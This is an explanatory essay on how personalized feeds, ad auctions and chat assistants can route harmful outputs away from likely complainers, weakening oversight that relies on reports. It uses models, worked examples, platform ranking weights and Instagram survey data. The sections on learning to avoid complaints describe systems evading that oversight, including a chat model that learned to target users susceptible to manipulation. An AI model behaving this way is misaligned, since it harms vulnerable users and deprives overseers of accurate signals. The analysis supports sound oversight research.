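# How personalization can hide harmful outputs from oversight that relies on complaints

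## How oversight by complaint works, and what personalization changes

Complaint-based oversight means finding harmful outputs by waiting for someone to report them, rate them down or complain about them. Social media platforms, AI companies and regulators learn this way about much of the harm they deal with. It works only when a harmful output reaches someone who objects to it and complains. Personalization uses data about a person to choose what they see or how an assistant answers them, which can make harmful outputs less likely to reach someone who would complain.

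Suppose a company puts up a billboard with a misleading advertisement for a slimming pill. Thousands of people with no interest in losing weight drive past, including a few pharmacists and employees of competitors. Any of them can complain to the regulator, though hardly any would have bought the pill. A bystander complaint is one like this, from someone who saw or learned of an output but was not the person harmed. Now suppose the company runs the same advertisement on a social network that shows it only to people it predicts will click. The pharmacists don't see it, and the people who do are mostly those who would like it to be true. They also can't find out who else received it.

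Andrejevic, Fordyce and colleagues (2021), in *Unregulated and segmented dark ads on social media*, call such advertisements "dark ads" because only the recipients can see them. In their leading example, the Liberal Party used Facebook's targeting tools during the 2019 Australian federal election to send a false claim about the Labor Party's tax policy to people interested in particular makes of car. They warn that advertisers could send false messages only to people unlikely to object or check the facts, but they did not measure how often this happens.

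Complaint figures don't settle the matter either. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) counts both complaints and "cases", each case being roughly one advertisement. According to the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*, outdoor advertising drew 883 complaints on 536 cases, about 1.6 per case, while paid advertising on websites, social media and apps drew 5,444 complaints on 4,808 cases, about 1.1 per case. Television advertising drew nearly four per case. We would expect this pattern if targeting reduced the number of bystanders who see each advertisement. But advertising in national newspapers, which print the same page for everyone, also drew about 1.1 complaints per case, so something other than personalization can produce a low ratio. One obvious possible explanation is audience size. Another is the subject of the complaint, since the ratio of complaints about offence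 to complaints about being misled is far higher for broadcast advertisements than for online ones.

A more basic problem is that the table omits advertisements nobody complained about. The quantity that matters for oversight is complaints per harm, meaning complaints received divided by harms that occurred, and the ASA's figures give only the number of complaints. The UK government's *Mapping online advertising issues and the industry and regulatory initiatives* partly attributes the lack of data on the scale of online advertising problems to limited detection and reporting.

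### Where complaints go

The most familiar channel is the report button, or flag. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, found flags on nearly every site that hosts user content, though how much users could express with them varied a good deal. On Vine, a short-video service, users could report a post with one click but couldn't give a reason. YouTube had users choose a reason from menus and sub-menus, and used their answers to decide which reports its staff should look at first. Flagged items then join a moderation queue. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, automated tools and human reviewers work through these items and can remove the post or ban the account.

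A report can change what the person who made it sees later, as well as lead to a post's removal. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, which describes how Instagram orders posts, explains that after a person reports something, the system will try to show that person less content like it. This is a sensible courtesy to the person who complained, but it also means that someone willing to report such posts is less likely to see the next one.

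Chat assistants usually put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Developers can use the ratings to compare versions of a model, and can also train on them to make the kinds of answers people disliked rarer. Regulators take complaints from the public by letter or web form and use them to open investigations. Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms, usually built from press coverage and submissions. They give researchers and policymakers cases to study, but an incident appears in a database only if several people pass it along.

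Platforms also use complaints to show that their content is being overseen. Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags give a platform free labor for an otherwise unmanageable task and let it present its decisions as the wishes of its community. A fall in reports can serve that second purpose because it looks like progress. It may be progress, but reports would also fall if harmful posts had merely stopped reaching the people who used to report them.

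### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known defense of relying on complaints comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that the US Congress, accused of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies, had instead chosen a different kind of supervision. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations and report them to Congress, and it acts when they do.

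They thought alarms were the better choice because other people do most of the watching. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody, and it can still miss conduct that does bother people because it checks only a sample. Statutes are also often so vague that legislators can't easily tell whether an agency has violated one until somebody complains.

Platforms have all these reasons to rely on complaints, and the volume of content is a stronger one. Crawford and Gillespie cite YouTube's claim that users were uploading more than 100 hours of video every minute. At that time, YouTube and Twitter reviewed only what somebody had flagged. Large platforms have since added extensive automated detection, but some laws still favor oversight by complaint. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content, but imposes no general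 obligation to monitor what users post.

Patrols are still in use, however. In their annual report for 2025, the ASA, the UK advertising regulator, and CAP, the committee that writes its advertising code, say that an automated monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements and that they resolved some 40,000 complaints. The ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* put 61% of its direct service resource into preventative and proactive work and 38% into complaints. Scanning is a form of direct measurement, which means looking for harmful outputs without waiting for a complaint. Direct measurement of a random sample can also estimate prevalence, the share of all views or conversations that contain a given kind of harmful output. Andrejevic and colleagues used another form, data donation, in which volunteers let researchers record what a platform shows them. Their volunteers installed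 a browser extension that copied the advertisements from their Facebook feeds.

Political scientists soon noticed that oversight by complaint is only as reliable as the people who complain. Bawn (1994) pointed out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that these people by definition have a stake in the decision, so Congress can't simply believe them. Platforms have met the same problem. Crawford and Gillespie recount how several Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as graphic sexual content. Facebook took it down, then put it back and apologized after a public row.

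False alarms are visible, but the error that matters here is silence. The economist Canice Prendergast built a model around it, which Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarize in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. A client of a public agency complains when the agency refuses a benefit and keeps quiet when it grants one, whether or not the decision was right. Students likewise complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), Prendergast observes that overseers investigate where a signal suggests a mistake, rather than at random. Mistakes that please the client therefore set off no investigation, so an agency under pressure from complaints has a reason to err in ways that please clients.

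Personalization works in much the same way, since as a system gets better at giving people what they welcome, more of its mistakes will be ones that nobody reports. One important difference is that a person who wrongly gets a benefit gains at the taxpayer's expense, while the person who buys the slimming pill loses money and so seems to have every reason to complain.

### Why a harmed person may stay silent

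*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. "Naming" is recognizing that an experience has been injurious. "Blaming" is holding a person or organization at fault and believing that something might be done. "Claiming" is asking whoever is responsible for a remedy, and if they refuse, there is a dispute. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years they took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

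A harm can drop out at any step, and the remedy depends on which one. Take three people who bought the pill. The first has liver damage from it and doesn't know. The second knows she wasted her money but blames her own lack of willpower. The third is sure the advertisement was dishonest and tells her sister so, but never gets round to filling in a complaint form. The first case is an unrecognized harm, one that the person does not see as harm and so cannot report. The other two are unreported harms, which the person notices but does not report. A simpler form might get the third buyer to complain, and a news story about misleading slimming advertisements might get the second to do so. No reporting tool will reach the first until she learns some other way that she is ill.

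Felstiner and colleagues say that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes, and that most of the loss comes early, often before anyone has complained to the party at fault. They wrote long before personalized feeds, so targeting did not create this silence, but it might worsen it, for example by isolating people. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reports on a review of 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming framework. The review found that the audiences involved in a problem affect whether it becomes a legal case. A fairly natural inference from the framework is that a friend can more easily warn someone that an advertisement is a swindle if the friend has seen it too.

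Unrecognized harm is hard to study because asking people about their symptoms can change what they notice. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that researchers can avoid this problem in some cases, for example by reading loan contracts to find house buyers injured by unfair ones. The same method works for an advertisement or a chat transcript if someone outside the conversation can obtain it.

### How feeds, auctions and assistants personalize

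A feed ranker is the software that decides which posts a person sees and in what order. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published the code for its main feed, and the trade publication PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the announcement to January 20, 2026. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. A model then predicts how likely this particular person is to take various actions on each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to rank the posts:

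$$\text{score}(\text{person}, \text{post}) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid \text{person}, \text{post})$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible actions and $w_a$ is the weight on each. Some of these actions are negative. Mintlify's documentation of the code lists fourteen predictions, including whether the person will mute or block the author or report the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code, counts about sixty, including the chance that the viewer will report the post.

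In a hypothetical example, a like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −50. One viewer has a 4% chance of liking the slimming-pill post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, which gives a score of 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035. Another has a 3% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of reporting it, which gives 0.03 − 0.5 = −0.47. The two are about equally likely to like the post, but the ranker shows it only to the first. A ranker of this type therefore favors people who will enjoy a post and also steers it away from the people most likely to complain about it, even if no one instructs it to hide anything.

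The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which examined the code that Twitter released in 2023, welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback because it lets people teach the feed what they don't want. This benefits individual users, but it makes reports less useful to anyone relying on them to find out what is in the feed.

Each advertising space is filled by an auction. Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook* explains that on Meta's platforms, the winner is the ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the person seeing the ad will do what the advertiser wants, and a quality score that reflects feedback such as people hiding the ad. If the pill company will pay $20 for a sale, showing its ad to a person with a 2% chance of buying is worth 40 cents, while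 showing it to a person with a 0.1% chance is worth 2 cents. The company will therefore tend to win the auction for the first person and lose it for the second, even if it never specified an audience. Quality scores can reduce this effect, since an ad that many people hide should do worse, but an ad that reaches few people inclined to hide it will receive little of that penalty.

A chat assistant with memory stores notes about the user, or retrieves passages from earlier conversations, and adds them to the text that the model reads before it answers. If a user says in March that she hates lectures and wants to lose ten kilos before her wedding, she may get a warmer answer about slimming pills in May than a stranger would. A feed or an auction chooses who sees an existing item, so other people may come across it too, but the assistant writes a new answer for one reader. Unless she shares it,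 nobody else outside the company sees it, so any complaint has to come from her.

### Receptive people, and the claim about them

A receptive user is someone likely to respond favorably to a given output, whether or not it harms them. Many people will click on the pill advertisement out of curiosity and lose only a minute. A vulnerable person is someone the output would be more likely to harm, or would harm more severely, and they may not be receptive. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may loathe slimming advertisements, suffer from every one of them, and report them all. A person can be receptive, vulnerable, or both without having been harmed, because actual harm depends on what happened after they saw the output.

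Platforms predict clicks, replies and viewing time rather than measuring receptiveness directly, and people also reply to things that make them furious. Stanford HAI's *Your "For You" Algorithm Disagrees with You*, an account of research on X's feed, describes engagement as a stand-in for interest and reports that the feed's content conflicted with users' stated values.

The claim that personalization hides harm from complaint-based oversight rests on two premises. The first is that targeting shifts exposure toward receptive people. This is plausible when an advertiser is paying for sales, but less so when a feed promotes posts that get angry replies, because it may show those posts to people who object to them. The second is that receptive people are less likely to complain about a given harm. This seems likely when the harm is hard to recognize or when people blame themselves for it. The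 claim is harder to support for outright fraud, because the people who respond to an offer are the ones who lose their money, and when the parcel never arrives, they know they were cheated.

If both premises hold, complaints give a distorted picture of harm because the cases people report differ systematically from those they don't, which is called a selection effect. Complaints can then fall while harm stays level or grows.

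## Why better targeting can cut complaints while harm grows

Whether complaints and harm part ways like this depends on four rates, and a model with two groups of people is enough to see how. Suppose a platform shows people some kind of output $N$ times. A share $s$ of those exposures goes to receptive users and the rest to unreceptive ones. An exposure harms a receptive user with probability $h_R$ and an unreceptive one with probability $h_O$. It also leads to an average of $c_R$ complaints if the user is receptive and $c_O$ if not, counting complaints from bystanders as well as from the people harmed. The expected numbers of harms $H$ and complaints $C$ are then

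$$H = N\,[\,s\,h_R + (1-s)\,h_O\,]$$

$$C = N\,[\,s\,c_R + (1-s)\,c_O\,]$$

Better targeting means a larger $s$. If nothing else changes, each exposure that moves from an unreceptive user to a receptive one adds $h_R - h_O$ to the harms and $c_R - c_O$ to the complaints. Either difference can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations.

| Harm per exposure | Complaints per exposure | What happens as targeting improves |
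|---|---|---|
| Higher for receptive users | Lower for receptive users | Harm rises, complaints fall |
| Higher for receptive users | Higher for receptive users | Both rise |
| Lower for receptive users | Lower for receptive users | Both fall |
| Lower for receptive users | Higher for receptive users | Harm falls, complaints rise |

With $N$ fixed, harm grows while complaints fall only when $h_R$ is above $h_O$ and $c_R$ is below $c_O$. If $h_R$ equals $h_O$, harm stays level while complaints fall. If harm and complaints both fall, the platform has improved. An overseer who has only the complaint count can't tell these cases apart.

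### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a platform shows the slimming-pill advertisement a million times. The advertisement harms 20% of receptive users, many of whom buy the pill, and 2% of everyone else. Receptive users make 5 complaints per 10,000 exposures, and everyone else makes 100. At first, only 10% of exposures go to receptive users. Better targeting later raises that share to 80%. Per million exposures, harms then more than quadruple, from 38,000 to 164,000, while complaints fall by almost three-quarters, from 9,050 to 2,400.

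Suppose the content is graphic war footage instead of the advertisement. It harms 2% of the people who stumble on it but only 0.5% of those who follow the war closely, and both groups complain at the same rates as they did about the pill. The same change in targeting then cuts harms from 18,500 to 8,000.

| | 10% of exposures to receptive users | 80% of exposures to receptive users |
|---|---|---|
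| Complaints, pill or footage | 9,050 | 2,400 |
| Harms from the pill | 38,000 | 164,000 |
| Harms from the footage | 18,500 | 8,000 |
| Complaints per harm, pill | 24% | 1.5% |
| Complaints per harm, footage | 49% | 30% |

An overseer who sees only complaint counts can't tell these two worlds apart. The overseer could look at the pill advertisement and see that it is harmful, but that would be measuring harm directly instead of relying on complaints.

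The example works even if receptive people are no more forgiving of a given harm than others. Suppose one harmed person in 400 complains in both groups. Harmed receptive users then make 500 complaints per million exposures, which is exactly the rate in the example. Harmed unreceptive users make only 50, so the other 9,950 complaints in that group must come from bystanders. Complaints then fall sharply because better targeting removes those bystanders from the audience.

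If more than about 5% of the harmed receptive users complained, $c_R$ would exceed $c_O$, and better targeting would increase complaints instead of reducing them. Whether the pill advertisement escapes notice therefore depends heavily on how many of its buyers complain.

The result also depends on holding the number of exposures, $N$, fixed. An advertiser who can find buyers more efficiently might buy fewer exposures, and if the total fell below about 232,000, the pill would do less harm than before the targeting improved. Or the advertisement might become so profitable that the company runs it far more. Complaints would then return to 9,050 only after about 3.8 million exposures and 618,000 harms.

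### What happens in a moderation queue

Suppose a platform sends an item to a human reviewer once 50 people have reported it. An item that the platform shows 10,000 times draws about 90 reports before targeting improves and 24 afterwards. The number of reports falls below 50 when receptive users make up more than about 53% of the item's audience.

The million exposures in the example would amount to 100 such items. If people report independently of each other, reviewers see practically all 100 before the change and practically none after it, because an item that draws 24 reports on average has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 50. So a 73% fall in reports nearly eliminates review, and the platform's count of items needing attention appears to improve even more than its count of reports.

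An item that keeps circulating will eventually reach 50 reports. With poor targeting, the pill advertisement gets there after about 5,500 exposures and roughly 210 harms. With good targeting, it takes about 20,800 exposures, and by then the advertisement has caused roughly 3,400 harms. In general, the harm done before review equals the threshold divided by the number of complaints per harm.

Lowering the threshold to 13 reports would roughly restore the old balance for these items, but the platform would have to know that the audience had changed, and reviewers would have to work through every other item that reached 13 reports. A threshold on reports per view would have the same problem, because that rate also falls by almost three-quarters. This kind of threshold hardly works for a chat assistant, because no single answer has enough readers to accumulate reports.

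### How a system can learn to avoid complaints

So far, the platform has improved its targeting for reasons unrelated to complaints. But many systems also penalize complaints, and such a system can reduce them either by withdrawing the output or by sending it to people who are unlikely to complain. Withdrawing the pill advertisement brings complaints to zero but loses a million exposures. Sending all million exposures to receptive users brings complaints down to 500 but causes 200,000 harms. A system rewarded for engagement and penalized for complaints will often score better by targeting receptive users.

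This can reinforce itself. Each report helps the system predict a little better who will report this kind of item, so it shows such items to fewer of those people and fewer reports come in. The low number of reports is then a reason to leave the item up.

X's feed has the elements needed for this loop. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X published its ranking weights in August 2026. The trade publication Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, lists them as 0.5 points for a like, around 20 for a copied link, −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. With these weights, a predicted report chance of just over 0.2% cancels out a like predicted with certainty.

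At the example's complaint rates, an unreceptive viewer's 1% chance of reporting a post lowers its score by 2.34 points, while a receptive viewer's 0.05% chance lowers it by 0.12. To make up the difference, the unreceptive viewer would have to be about 11 percentage points more likely to copy the link. That could happen, but for most posts the penalty will probably determine which viewer the post scores higher for. Social Media Today also says that the penalties apply only to the individual viewer, not to the post's wider reach. A moderator might still remove the post for everyone, but only after someone sees and reports it.

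Published code is not always a good guide to what a platform does. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that all 30 ranking weights in the code X released in 2025 had a default value of zero, with the real values set outside the release. It also found stretches of old, unused code. The newer figures supply some of what was missing, but outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published code, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms adjust such weights frequently.

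A platform may have a reason to route items this way even if complaints carry no penalty. The closest formal precedent is the economic model in *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024). Users in the model receive a news article and can see its slant and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true. Each user can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means calling it out as misinformation. A user gains from sharing if others share the article further and loses if they dislike it. Only sharing passes the article on. The platform sets how likely each user is to see what another shares, and it aims to maximize engagement.

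The platform does best by connecting everybody when an article looks reliable, and by keeping like-minded people together when it is unreliable. Like-minded people are inclined to believe the article, so they are unlikely to dislike it. Among people with mixed views, somebody would object and the article would stop spreading. Platforms have more reason to keep like-minded people together when society is more polarized and the article more divisive.

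This is a mathematical result about an incentive, so it can't establish that any platform behaves this way. The model also assumes that users are perfectly rational, and its dislikes are rebukes to whoever shared the article, whereas reports go to an overseer. But in the model, the platform separates questionable content from its likely critics simply because critics reduce engagement. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered a regulator that limits how much misinformation may circulate, and found that strict limits can make the spread worse unless the regulator monitors platforms and penalizes violations properly. A regulator that monitored platforms by counting complaints would rely on a signal that the platform's routing reduces.

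A system can also change its audience. People who dislike what they see may leave, which raises the share of receptive users even if targeting doesn't improve, and those who stay may come to like the content more. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in a simulated news service in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They scored recommendation algorithms on how well each predicted clicks. An algorithm can raise that score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

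The experiment tested whether the training method affected how much users changed. The simulation was built so that recommendations would affect users, so the fact that they changed is not itself a finding. Some of the algorithms were also trained by repeatedly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best, which rewards whatever works over a longer period. These algorithms shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further, and they changed the user base more than other algorithms that performed equally well. Moving algorithms between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

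Krueger and colleagues rewarded prediction rather than an absence of complaints, so their result applies here only by analogy. In a separate experiment, however, a chat model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to target the 2% who were susceptible to manipulation.

### Complaints as missing data

In statistical terms, unreported harms are missing data. If every harm had the same 1% chance of leading to a complaint, whoever suffered it and however bad it was, an overseer could roughly estimate the total by multiplying complaints by 100. With personalization, though, the data that led the platform to show someone the pill advertisement may also predict that she won't complain about it, in which case the harms are missing not at random.

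The economist Charles Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible when researchers simply observe a population. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because each new batch has its own gaps. If the platform ran the pill advertisement and the war footage ten times as often, it would get 24,000 complaints about each and still not know which was doing more harm. The 2020 review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* makes the same point, that the problem doesn't improve without a different and better type of data.

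Manski recommends giving the whole range of answers that fit the evidence, and narrowing it only with assumptions that one can defend. The number of harms is the number of complaints divided by complaints per harm. If an overseer has 2,400 complaints and is confident only that complaints per harm lies between 1.5% and 30%, there were between about 8,000 and 160,000 harms. Assuming exactly 10% would give a single figure of 24,000, but that precision would come entirely from the assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

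By the same arithmetic, a drop in complaints from 9,050 to 2,400 is progress only if complaints per harm dropped by a factor of less than about 3.8. A factor of 1.6, as with the war footage, would mean that harm fell, while a factor of 16, as with the pill, would mean that it grew. Someone who sees only the complaint totals can't tell which happened.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had much the same problem, because testing went mostly to people with symptoms or a known contact. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) worked out what the test results could establish. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020, so without any assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that between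 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions put the rate between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still a huge range but excludes nearly half the possibilities. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) lowered the upper limit further by restricting how selective the testing could have been, which is similar to assuming a range for complaints per harm.

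It was reasonable to assume that untested people were healthier than tested people, since feeling ill was a reason to get a test. The equivalent assumption for complaints, that people who stay silent suffer harm no more often than people who complain, is much harder to defend when bystanders make many of the complaints. In the pill example, unreceptive users account for 83% of complaints and about 2% of harms after the targeting improves.

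This can also send an overseer to the wrong people. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) develop a statistical test for incident reports. They call complaints per harm the "report-to-incidence ratio" and prove that a group over-represented among reports also suffers more than its share of harm, provided its ratio isn't too far above the average. In their illustration, no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. Unreceptive users in the pill example have a ratio 34 times the average. An overseer who assumed a ratio 1.25 times the average would conclude that these users suffered harm at more than three times the average rate, when their true rate is about an eighth of the average.

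Dai and colleagues say that the necessary reporting rates can't be estimated directly from the reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the same problem in reports that residents send to public agencies. Few reports from a neighborhood might mean few problems or few people reporting them. Sampling exposures at random avoids this ambiguity. Among 1,000 randomly chosen exposures after the change in targeting, a reviewer who could recognize the harm would expect to find about 164 cases for the pill and 8 for the footage.

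### Do the premises hold?

As with the war footage, receptive people may be better off for getting what they want. Targeting can also spare people who would be hurt, such as the person recovering from an eating disorder who reports every slimming advertisement. If complaints fall because she has stopped seeing the advertisements, she benefits, even though overseers no longer get her reports.

The model also holds the harm and complaint rates constant as targeting improves, which is doubtful. After reaching the keenest customers, a platform may move on to people who are only mildly interested and buy less. It may also show the same person the advertisement thirty times, but she can waste money on a first bottle only once. In either case, harm would rise more slowly than the formula implies.

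Another objection is that badly harmed people complain more. Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, provides good evidence for this. Normally nobody can calculate how often harmed people complain, because nobody has a list of them. But for *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval found nine fraud cases in which the authorities had obtained the company's own customer records, and compared these with complaints to government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus.

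In the five cases where victims lost roughly $30 to $110 each, there were 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the four where they lost about $500 or more, there were 28 to 144. SimplePure, a dietary supplement seller in the low-loss group, had 681,124 victims and 650 complaints, or about one per 1,000. If the slimming-pill buyers complained that rarely, better targeting would easily hide the harm. If they complained as often as victims of MoneyNow, a business-opportunity scheme that cost people about $2,800 each, better targeting would increase complaints.

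The objection is correct for large losses, so targeting seems most likely to hide harms that are small for each person but affect many people, and these can add up. The largest of Raval's cases had over 12 million victims who lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and it drew one complaint for every $115,000 to $260,000 lost, compared with one for about every $19,000 in MoneyNow.

In all five low-loss cases, the complaint rate was below 1.5%, the lowest rate used to calculate the range of 8,000 to 160,000 harms. Pressing a report button is easier than writing to an agency, so complaints per harm may well be higher on platforms. But Raval could only study frauds that had led to completed legal action and at least 150 complaints, which leaves out any whose victims complained even less often.

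The same records show that willingness to complain varies between communities. After adjusting for other characteristics of an area, Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents goes from zero to 100%, and by 43% for Hispanic residents. The gap appeared for both large and small losses, which counts against the idea that people didn't know they had been cheated or where to complain. When Raval corrected national complaint figures for this gap, heavily Black areas had more than three times the estimated fraud rate of areas with few Black residents, though their raw complaint rate was only slightly higher. This evidence doesn't involve personalized feeds, but a fraudster who targeted these areas would get fewer complaints per victim without trying to.

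Evidence from smartphones suggests that better targeting can also increase complaints. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, used this change as a natural experiment and found that restricting tracking significantly reduced complaints about fraud. If tracking had mainly steered fraud toward people who don't complain, restricting it should have increased complaints. The result looks more like the case in which harm and complaints rise together. However, the drop was largest for complaints about misuse of personal information. A thief who misuses someone's card details doesn't need a receptive victim, and the victim has a good chance of noticing because the charge appears on the statement.

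## Surveys set against report counts

Complaints miss a lot of harm even without personalization. Raval could estimate how much because nine fraudulent companies had kept customer records, but nobody has a list of everyone who had a bad experience on a social network. Instead, a company or regulator usually surveys a sample of people about what happened to them, then compares their answers with the number of reports.

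### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The most detailed example is the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey (BEEF), which Instagram ran in the summer of 2021. Instagram (2024) describes the survey's method and results in slides that later became a court exhibit. The researchers asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem, including whether they had ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram and whether anyone there had insulted, threatened or excluded them. Users could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. These options came from TRIPS, an older Meta survey. According to the TRIPS documentation, which appears in Béjar (2023), *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, the "longer ago" option keeps people from counting old experiences as recent ones.

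Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, which the software picked at random. Anyone who had encountered any of the five then got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it. Tsuji (2025) reports 270,000 responses in *Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children*.

Instagram also surveyed a holdout group, from which it had withheld its well-being teams' recent changes. Compared with this group, fewer ordinary users had seen violent images that bothered them and fewer had trouble posting, but more worried about how Instagram used their data. Differences in report counts between the two groups would be harder to interpret, because a product change can also affect how willing people are to report.

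In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. This figure covers more than harmful content, since the full list of 22 problems includes the app freezing or crashing, seeing too many advertisements, and feeling that too few people see one's posts. Too many advertisements ranked highest on a score combining how many people had a problem with how often they had it. Instagram asked who caused the problem for only 12 of the 22, because the question made no sense for the rest.

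The 51.6% figure probably understates the share of users who met at least one of the 22 problems in a week, since nobody answered questions about the other 17. If the problems occurred independently of one another, the share would be about 96%. The true share is probably lower than that, because some people run into many problems and others into few.

### From 51,000 bad experiences to ten removals

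Arturo Béjar led user protection at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. On October 5, 2021, he sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, an email titled *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Béjar, 2021). He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those people, 1% reported it, and 2% of those who reported it had the content taken down.

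For every 100,000 users, about 51,000 have a bad experience in a week, 510 report it, and about 10 get the content removed. An overseer who counts reports sees 1% of the people affected, and one who counts removals sees 0.02%.

The 1% is a rough estimate of complaints per harm. It is probably too low for harmful content, because people can't flag some bad experiences, such as a crash, the way they flag a post. If only half of the 51,000 had experienced something they could report, the 510 reports would represent 2% of them, and if only a fifth had, 5%. On the other hand, someone who has four bad experiences in a week and reports one still counts as a person who reported, which could make the estimate too high. The email doesn't include a source for the 1%, so a more precise estimate isn't possible.

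In the slimming-pill example, better targeting reduces complaints as long as fewer than about 5% of the harmed receptive users complain. Instagram's users seem to complain less often than that, so better targeting can hide harm among them. However, the survey covered average users and didn't single out receptive ones. The 1% rate is also reasonably consistent with fraud, since it falls between the complaint rates Raval found for small and large losses.

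Some other figures in the email were wrong. It gave the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week as 24.4%, which the research team later revised to 13%. According to Béjar's notes, the first figure covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. The slides put those teenagers at 54.1% of the age group, and 54.1% of 24.4% is about 13%, which matches the revised figure. The mistake didn't affect the 51%.

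Béjar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that in his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. The low removal rate therefore does not mean that Instagram ignored 98% of valid complaints. In an example from his email, his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, and somebody commented that she should get back to the kitchen. This upset her a great deal, but it was nowhere near a violation. Béjar did not think that more reviewers would solve this, and asked Meta to find out what was upsetting people and how much of it broke any rule.

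He also testified that the content looked benign to Facebook's staff in half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences. This is a problem for replacing complaints with expert review, because a reviewer who drew those posts in a random sample would have judged them harmless. The reviewer lacks the teenager's knowledge of who wrote the post and what happened at school that day.

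### Can the answers be trusted?

Meta has disputed what such surveys can show. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. A company spokesperson said the 19% figure came from asking users, not from reviewing posts. *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* (Swift, 2026) reports that a Meta vice president disputed testimony that the company's leaked research showed a high prevalence of bullying and other harmful content.

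Mosseri has a point about survey errors, but they would have to be enormous for the report count to be a good measure of bad experiences. For the 510 reports to represent even half of the people who had bad experiences, 98% of those who answered yes would have to be wrong. Some error is likely, since people misremember, and those who have just had a bad week may be more eager to answer. About a third of BEEF's respondents also quit before the last question, which asked their age, so the age breakdowns cover only those who finished.

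Meta prefers to report prevalence, a measure of content that breaks its rules, which it publishes in its Community Standards Enforcement Reports. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge found that these reports did not sufficiently inform the public about the risks to young users. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common those problems are. Prevalence and survey figures can both be correct, since the comment about the kitchen adds to the survey figure but not to prevalence.

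### What people do instead of reporting

BEEF respondents most often said they had dealt with a bad experience by blocking or muting the account, followed by closing Instagram. The least common response was changing privacy settings, and the second least common was talking to a parent or close friend. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, also found in surveys of minors that they used blocking tools more than reporting tools.

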